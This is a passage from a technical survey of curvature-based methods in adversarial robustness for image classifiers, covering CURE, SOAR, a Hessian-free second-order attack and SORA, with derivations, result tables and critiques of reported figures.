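These worst-case scores don't measure the conflict between l2 and l-infinity, because elastic distortions and pixel shifts were generally the hardest attacks and none of the defences had been trained on every attack type. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues found that longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, a decline they traced to the elastic attacks. Adding a million synthetic images also raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same.

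## Curvature in attacks and in training, 2019 to 2026

Adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss only indirectly, through the attacked images it adds. Since late 2018, several groups have penalised curvature directly during training or used it to build stronger attacks.

### Curvature as a training penalty

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, first measured what adversarial training does to the Hessian of the loss. They trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on images attacked with DeepFool. The Hessian's eigenvalues, averaged over 100 test images, shrank sharply. The network's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 61.0% under FGSM with a budget of 4, and from 0.2% to 56.9% under 20-step PGD. One gradient step does almost as much damage as twenty when the loss is nearly linear, which would explain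 why the two final accuracies are close.

They then derived how curvature affects robustness for two classes and a quadratic loss. Let c be the rise in loss needed for a misclassification and λ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the gradient g points along the leading eigenvector, the smallest l2 change that fools the network has length

(‖g‖ / λ) · ( √(1 + 2λc / ‖g‖²) − 1 )

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 0.5, this length is 0.50 for a flat loss, 0.33 for λ = 3 and 0.20 for λ = 15. If the gradient points elsewhere, the theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the length. By the same formula, a smaller gradient also increases the length, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that training for small gradients can merely produce gradient masking.

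Over 1,000 test images, the average cosine similarity between the gradient and the leading eigenvector was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it. Two random directions would have a similarity of about 0.02. A second-order attack therefore has little to gain on a network trained this way. If no eigenvalue is negative, a step along a gradient with a similarity of 0.90 gets at least 81% of the quadratic gain available along the eigenvector, plus the whole first-order gain. This may help explain why the S-O attack of Li and colleagues improved so little over PGD on CIFAR-10.

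To test whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained for low curvature directly. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over Gaussian vectors z. Estimating this average well would take many gradients, and only a few eigenvalues are large. CURE therefore uses a single direction that tends to have high curvature, the sign of the gradient, and adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

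‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖², with z = sign(g) / ‖sign(g)‖

The researchers deliberately used a finite step h of 1.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. The class scores of a ReLU network have a Hessian of exactly zero at almost every point, so an infinitesimal step would miss the bends that matter to an attacker.

CURE perturbs the input in the same direction as FGSM training, but it penalizes changes in the gradient along the step instead of high loss at the end. This makes a degenerate minimum harder to reach.

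After 20 epochs of CURE, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 36.3% accuracy under PGD with an l-infinity budget of 8, and a wide ResNet kept 41.4%. The corresponding adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 43.7% and 45.8%. More PGD steps lowered the wide CURE network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and the gradient-free attack SPSA left it at 44.5%. Under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 33.70% for the CURE ResNet-18 and 38.50% for the wide ResNet. Both lost about three points, as the Mądry network did, so their robustness was real. Low curvature therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the effect of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings.

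Other methods reduce curvature through network design. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that using activation functions with lower curvature largely prevents robust overfitting. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes an upper limit on a network's curvature from that of its layers. Training can penalise this limit or reward the certified distance derived from it. CURE samples the curvature at only one nearby point, so it offers no such guarantee.

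### The SOAR bound

CURE penalises only the second-order part of the Taylor expansion. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, penalise an upper bound on the whole expansion, including the gradient. SOAR stands for second-order adversarial regularizer. The derivation has four steps:

1. Append the number 1 to the perturbation δ to form a longer vector δ′. Combine the Hessian and the gradient into one matrix M, with H in the upper left, g along the right and bottom edges, and 1 in the corner. The expansion then becomes L(x) + ½ δ′ᵀMδ′ − ½.
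2. Enclose the l-infinity cube in an l2 ball of radius ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values. Maximising a quadratic function over the cube is computationally intractable in general, while the ball is easy to handle.
3. Within the ball, δ′ has a squared length of at most dε² + 1. The quadratic term is therefore at most ½(dε² + 1) times the spectral norm of M, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value.
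4. Replace the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is at least as large. Random vectors can estimate it.

The resulting penalty is

½ (dε² + 1) · E‖Mz‖

where z is a Gaussian vector. As in CURE, the difference between two gradients supplies the product with H.

The last step treats the Frobenius norm as the average of ‖Mz‖, but it is the square root of the average of ‖Mz‖². The average of ‖Mz‖ can be up to 20% smaller than the spectral norm, so the stated bound can fail. For example, suppose that on CIFAR-10, with a budget of ε = 8/255, every entry of the gradient g has size ε and H = ggᵀ. The quadratic approximation can then rise by 7.6 within the budget, but the bound is only 6.0. Squaring ‖Mz‖ before averaging would fix this.

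The second step matters more in practice because it makes the bound very loose. On CIFAR-10, the ball has a radius of 1.74 and a much larger volume than the cube. At the end of SOAR training, PGD reached an average loss of 7.0 in the cube and 20.15 in the ball.

Ma and colleagues also found that evaluating the penalty at the clean image leads to gradient masking. They explain this with logistic regression, where the gradient and the Hessian vanish once the model is correct and confident. Training can therefore shrink the penalty by raising the model's confidence instead of making it robust. Networks trained this way gave the top class an average probability of 99.99%. They then evaluated the penalty at an attacked image, made with a random start and one sign step within half the budget. This lowered the average to 97.71%, still far above the 70.33% of a PGD-trained network.

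### High accuracy under PGD, low accuracy under AutoAttack

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for small ResNet-10 networks, with an l-infinity perturbation limit of 8/255. The first-order penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which follows from the Taylor argument without its Hessian term.

| Attack | PGD training | TRADES | First-order penalty | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
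| None | 80.64% | 75.61% | 65.84% | 87.95% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 42.86% | 45.38% | 32.28% | 56.06% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 41.57% | 44.69% | 31.15% | 53.40% |
| Square Attack | 47.84% | 46.16% | 35.92% | 35.94% |
| FAB | 39.68% | 40.64% | 27.92% | 20.22% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 38.99% | 40.27% | 27.56% | 18.25% |

SOAR has the highest clean accuracy in the table and by far the highest accuracy under PGD. Under the strongest attack, its accuracy is the lowest, below even that of the first-order penalty. Adding the Hessian raised accuracy under PGD by 24 points but lowered it under the targeted attack by nine. More PGD steps would not have revealed this weakness, since accuracy was still 54.69% after 1,000 steps.

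*Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap for a SOAR-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 56.06% accuracy under PGD and 19.66% under AutoAttack. Its clean and PGD accuracies exactly match the ResNet-10 figures in the table, so probably only the AutoAttack score is a new measurement.

Ma and colleagues offer three explanations. SOAR may overfit to attacks on the cross-entropy loss, it may rely partly on gradient masking, or the Taylor approximation may be too inaccurate to protect the network at the full budget.

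The first two are hard to separate and have the most support. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered the SOAR network's accuracy much more than either attack on the cross-entropy did. On the PGD-trained network, it was the weakest of the attacks listed. Very confident predictions would produce this pattern because they weaken attacks on the cross-entropy.

If the third explanation is right, SOAR should do better at smaller budgets. At 4/255, accuracy under targeted APGD was 52.64% for the SOAR network and 60.11% for the PGD-trained one. The gap had narrowed, but SOAR was still behind.

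The researchers had checked for masking with two kinds of black-box attack before they ran AutoAttack. SOAR kept 68.57% accuracy under SimBA, which uses the network's scores, and at least 79% under transferred examples. It did better than the other ResNet-10 defences against both. Square Attack, which also uses only the scores, later left 35.94%, so SimBA had missed many adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues argue that SOAR is not a failed defence, since a network that relied on masking alone would fall to 0% under gradient-free attacks. Their argument is fair, but the remaining robustness is less than half of what ordinary PGD training gives.

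SOAR was also hard to train. Training again led to catastrophic overfitting, and the researchers had to start from a pretrained network, clip the penalty's gradient and stop early. They also could not reproduce the published CURE results with either the public code or their own. The CURE networks that Croce and Hein tested are as robust as claimed, so the doubt is about how easily others can repeat the training.

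### The Hessian-free attack

*Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, the 2022 version of the paper by Qian and colleagues, uses curvature to attack. The S-O attack averages its gradients over symmetric noise, which cancels most of the curvature term. The Hessian-free attack keeps that term and aims for the direction H⁻¹g, the gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Hessian. "Hessian-free" means that the attack never stores H. Each of its steps works as follows:

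1. Compute the gradient g at the current image.
2. Compute products of H with other vectors by finite differences, with a small step η. Each product takes one additional gradient.
3. Build up the vectors g, Hg, H²g and so on. All the combinations of the first m vectors form the m-dimensional Krylov subspace.
4. Use the generalized minimum residual method (GMRES), a standard solver for linear equations, to find the combination δ for which Hδ comes closest to g. Add vectors until the remaining error falls below a threshold.
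5. Move the image along δ, return it to the permitted region, and repeat.

A two-pixel example shows why a few products with H can replace its inverse. If H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and g = (1, 1), then Hg = (4, 1) and H⁻¹g = (0.25, 1). Since H⁻¹g = 1.25g − 0.25Hg, one product with H is enough to compute it.

Real images need a larger m. At the recommended thresholds, it is between 43 and 71 on MNIST, between 65 and 117 on CIFAR-10, and between 746 and 1,324 on ImageNet. Qian and colleagues stress that the attack needs fewer than four steps, compared with 7 or 20 for PGD, but each step uses many gradients. Three steps on CIFAR-10 require about 200 to 360, as many as 20-step PGD with 10 to 18 restarts. Attacking the whole CIFAR-10 dataset took an hour longer than with AutoAttack on the same graphics card.

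These dimensions are also larger than an exact Hessian would produce. On a ReLU network with ten classes, H has a rank of at most ten and g lies in the space that H spans, so the solver should finish within ten products with H. The extra dimensions must come from kinks in the loss or from rounding error in the finite differences. Rounding error is plausible because the researchers recommend an η of at most 0.00001. If the gradient has length 1 and is spread evenly over an MNIST image, this η shifts each pixel by about 0.0000004, only six times the spacing of 32-bit numbers just below 1.

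Qian and colleagues chose GMRES because they consider the Hessian non-symmetric. GMRES still works, but the Hessian of a smooth loss is always symmetric, so a solver for symmetric systems would use less time and memory.

### Does the inverse Hessian point uphill?

The 2022 and 2024 papers derive the direction by setting the derivative of the quadratic approximation, g + Hδ, to zero. This gives δ = −H⁻¹g, but both papers omit the minus sign.

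A full step of −H⁻¹g changes the quadratic approximation of the loss by −½ gᵀH⁻¹g, and a full step of H⁻¹g changes it by 1.5 gᵀH⁻¹g, so one step raises it when the other lowers it. When the curvature is upward in some directions and downward in others, gᵀH⁻¹g can be positive or negative, so neither step is guaranteed to raise the approximation. The table shows this for a Hessian with diagonal entries 4 and −2.

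| Gradient | Change along −H⁻¹g | Change along H⁻¹g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| (2, 1) | −0.25 | +0.75 |

If all the eigenvalues are positive, −H⁻¹g leads to the minimum of the approximation, the worst place for an attacker, and H⁻¹g leads uphill. ReLU networks have no negative eigenvalues at almost every point, so the published sign is the useful one for them. But the justification given for the step no longer applies, because the step doesn't lead to a maximum of the approximation. It is a gradient step that shrinks most in the directions where the loss curves upward most. Yao and colleagues had tested this kind of step in 2018 and found it weaker than a plain gradient step.

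The papers also present a proof that the attack is superior to PGD. It limits the difference between the attack's loss and the highest possible loss to

2ε‖g‖ + 2ε²‖H‖ + ε³M/3

where M here bounds the third derivatives. The argument uses only the fact that both perturbations lie within the budget. PGD satisfies the same bound, as does leaving the image unchanged.

### The reported scores

The case for the attack therefore depends on the experiments. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 networks with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Qian and colleagues, who call the S-O attack ASOD, wrote their own version because its code was not public.

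| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | S-O | Hessian-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 80.64 | 42.86 | 40.59 | 40.32 | 38.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.61 | 45.38 | 41.34 | 43.49 | 40.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hessian-free | 85.47 | 54.72 | 45.98 | 47.73 | 49.27 |
| MNIST | PGD | 86.34 | 55.89 | 49.10 | 20.20 | 30.85 |
| MNIST | TRADES | 85.98 | 53.87 | 40.27 | 39.76 | 38.32 |
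| MNIST | Hessian-free | 87.62 | 60.13 | 39.10 | 49.45 | 47.53 |
| ImageNet-100 | PGD | 78.26 | 55.37 | 48.66 | – | 40.31 |
| ImageNet-100 | TRADES | 82.91 | 56.09 | 47.25 | – | 40.05 |
| ImageNet-100 | Hessian-free | 84.50 | 62.84 | 52.99 | – | 47.90 |

On the PGD-trained and TRADES networks, the Hessian-free attack reduces accuracy more than AutoAttack does in every row, by one to two points on CIFAR-10 and seven to eight on ImageNet-100. Networks trained on the Hessian-free attack's examples have the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on both datasets.

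The MNIST rows are not credible. The budget of 8/255 is about a tenth of the usual 0.3, and a smaller budget can only make an attack harder. Croce and Hein found that the published Madry and TRADES networks have accuracies of 88.50% and 92.81% under AutoAttack at 0.3, yet the networks in the table reach only 49.10% and 40.27% at 8/255. Even without an attack, they misclassify about 14% of the digits, compared with less than 2% for the published networks. Qian and colleagues also report that an undefended MNIST network has 0.07% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, while Madry and colleagues reported 6.4% for their undefended network at 0.3.

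Some of the MNIST figures seem to come from a different dataset. For a SOAR-trained ResNet-18 on MNIST, Qian and colleagues list accuracies of 87.95% on clean images, 67.15% under FGSM, 56.06% under PGD and 18.25% under AutoAttack. Ma and colleagues had reported the same four numbers for a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10, but their 18.25% was for targeted APGD alone.

The CIFAR-10 baselines have the same problem. The clean, FGSM and PGD scores of the PGD-trained ResNet-18 are identical to those Ma and colleagues reported for their PGD-trained ResNet-10. Independently trained networks of different sizes would almost never match on all three scores to a hundredth of a point. If the PGD scores come from one network and the Hessian-free scores from another, the difference between them does not measure the strength of the attack.

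The training results are also less impressive beside those of PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on Hessian-free examples kept 45.98% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Jin and colleagues reached 47.1% with ordinary PGD training of a ResNet-18 at the same budget. On MNIST, by the Hessian-free researchers' own figures, accuracy under AutoAttack was ten points lower after training on Hessian-free examples than after PGD training. Like other defences, this one looks best against the attack used in training. On all the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks trained on Hessian-free examples, AutoAttack was at least as strong as the Hessian-free attack or within two points of it.

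Qian and colleagues say their perturbations are harder to see, citing a higher peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of how small the changes are. The reported ratios don't fit the stated perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, FGSM at 8/255 changes almost every pixel value by 8 levels out of 255, which gives a ratio of about 30 decibels, but the paper lists 74.70.

Three tests would settle most of this: a comparison with PGD using the same number of gradients, a run with the curvature terms removed so that only g remains, and an evaluation on the published Madry and TRADES networks. The researchers ran none of these tests, though they varied the difference step, the solver's threshold and the number of attack steps. *SORA* cites the method as a second-order approach but leaves it out of the defences it compares. The claim that this attack beats AutoAttack deserves little weight until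 someone repeats the experiments on standard networks.

### Fitting to one step size

*SORA*, presented at ICML in 2026, uses curvature to choose the step size in one-step adversarial training. It starts from an observation about catastrophic overfitting.

The researchers took a network that had collapsed during FGSM training with a budget of 8/255 and attacked it with other FGSM step sizes. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. A robust network would be more accurate at 2/255, because a smaller step normally does less harm. When the steps went against the gradient, accuracy was low at −6/255 and high at −2/255. The network had reached a degenerate minimum, which the researchers call epsilon overfitting. Along the line of the attack, it had learned to lower the loss at the distance where training examples fall, but the loss remained high between that point and the original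 image.

A fixed, large step encourages this because it puts every training example at the same distance from its original image. A method that shortens its step when the loss starts to curve would produce examples in the high-loss region in between, and training could lower the loss there.

### Measuring curvature with two gradients

*SORA* detects the bending with a measure called PertAlign, the cosine similarity between two gradients of the loss with respect to the image. The first is the gradient used to make the attack, and the second is the gradient at the attacked image. One-step training already computes the first. It also sends a gradient back through the whole network to update the weights, and extending that calculation by one layer, to the pixels, gives the second, so the measure adds almost no computation.

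If the two gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3), PertAlign is 24/25 = 0.96. If the second is (−4, 3), PertAlign is 0, because the gradient that the attack followed is perpendicular to the gradient where it ended.

For a small step α in the direction v, the gradient changes by about αHv. A change parallel to g alters only its length, so the cosine depends on the rest:

1 − PertAlign ≈ ½ α² · ‖part of Hv perpendicular to g‖² / ‖g‖²

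PertAlign measures only part of the curvature. In a two-class network with ReLU units, the loss curves only along its gradient, so PertAlign stays at 1 until the step switches a ReLU unit on or off.

During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall around update 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around update 3,825. This 50-update warning is useful because most one-step methods cannot recover after the collapse. GradAlign, an older measure that also compares gradients at two points, fell at the same time as PertAlign but takes extra computation.

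### The step-size rule

SORA does not use PertAlign itself to set the step size, but a related ratio that also depends on the gradient's length. Let p be the sign of g. Along p, the quadratic approximation of the loss is

L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½ α² pᵀHp

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g. If the loss curves downward along p, this peaks at α = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp. The gradient g′ at the attacked image supplies the curvature, since g′ ≈ g + αHp. Substituting it gives a peak at

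α / (1 − r), with r = pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁

The ratio r is the slope along p after the step divided by the slope before it. If r is 1 or more, the loss is not bending downward, and SORA takes the largest step allowed, 2ε. Otherwise it takes the step given by the formula, with 0.02 in place of α, capped at 2ε.

For example, suppose g = (3, −4), so p = (1, −1) and ‖g‖₁ = 7. If the gradient after the step is (1, −2.5), the slope along p has fallen from 7 to 3.5, so r = 0.5 and the next step is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. At a budget of 8/255, the cap is 0.063, and the formula gives a smaller value only when r is below about 0.68. The rule does not locate the peak exactly because of the constant. If the first step in this example were 0.06, the quadratic peak would be at 0.12.

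SORA keeps a running average of r and applies it to the next batch, so it needs no extra gradients. To vary its examples, it draws a separate step size for each pixel value, between zero and the computed maximum. It doesn't project the result back into the budget, so with a random start of up to ε, a pixel can change by as much as 3ε during training.

SORA's full title refers to "second-order attacks", but the curvature changes only the length of the step, and the direction is still the sign of the gradient. The exact Hessian would be useless here for ReLU networks because it has no negative eigenvalues, so the formula would always give the largest step. The kinks between the two points make r fall below 1.

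### Results on harder datasets

On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the largest step almost throughout training, which suggests that the loss stayed close to linear and the step rarely needed adapting. It adjusted the step constantly on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for an 18-layer ResNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255. N-FGSM adds stronger random noise than usual before the FGSM step and omits the projection. AAER penalises attacked images that have a lower loss than their clean versions.

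| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

On PathMNIST, N-FGSM and AAER both collapsed, while SORA did not. On ImageNet-100, neither N-FGSM nor AAER collapsed, and SORA's robust accuracy was only 1.4 points higher than AAER's and 3.0 points higher than N-FGSM's. Its clean accuracy was eight to nine points higher than theirs.

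The PathMNIST gap is partly due to how the methods were compared. Each method used the same settings on every dataset, and the competitors' settings came from earlier work. The researchers argue that tuning for each dataset would cancel the computational advantage of one-step training. They also searched for better settings but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets. Two other methods, ELLE and MultiGrad, stayed robust on PathMNIST but needed much more time or memory.

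To find out which parts of SORA matter, the researchers removed or changed them one at a time on PathMNIST.

| Version | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SORA | 84.69% | 57.51% | 45.56% |
| No random step size per pixel value | 85.67% | 58.89% | 45.35% |
| Step size clamped | 86.82% | 52.02% | 34.08% |
| No adaptive step size | 89.93% | 28.30% | 17.23% |

The adaptive step size accounts for 28 points of accuracy under PGD, which is good evidence that the curvature estimate helps. Random step sizes for each pixel value made almost no difference, although *SORA* presents them as a remedy for epsilon overfitting. However, the ablation scores are not a reliable measure of robust accuracy. Full SORA kept 45.56% under 10-step PGD but only 35.54% under AutoAttack, a wider gap than the three to five points that Pang and colleagues found after well-tuned multi-step training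 on CIFAR-10. Some of the differences between the versions could change under AutoAttack.
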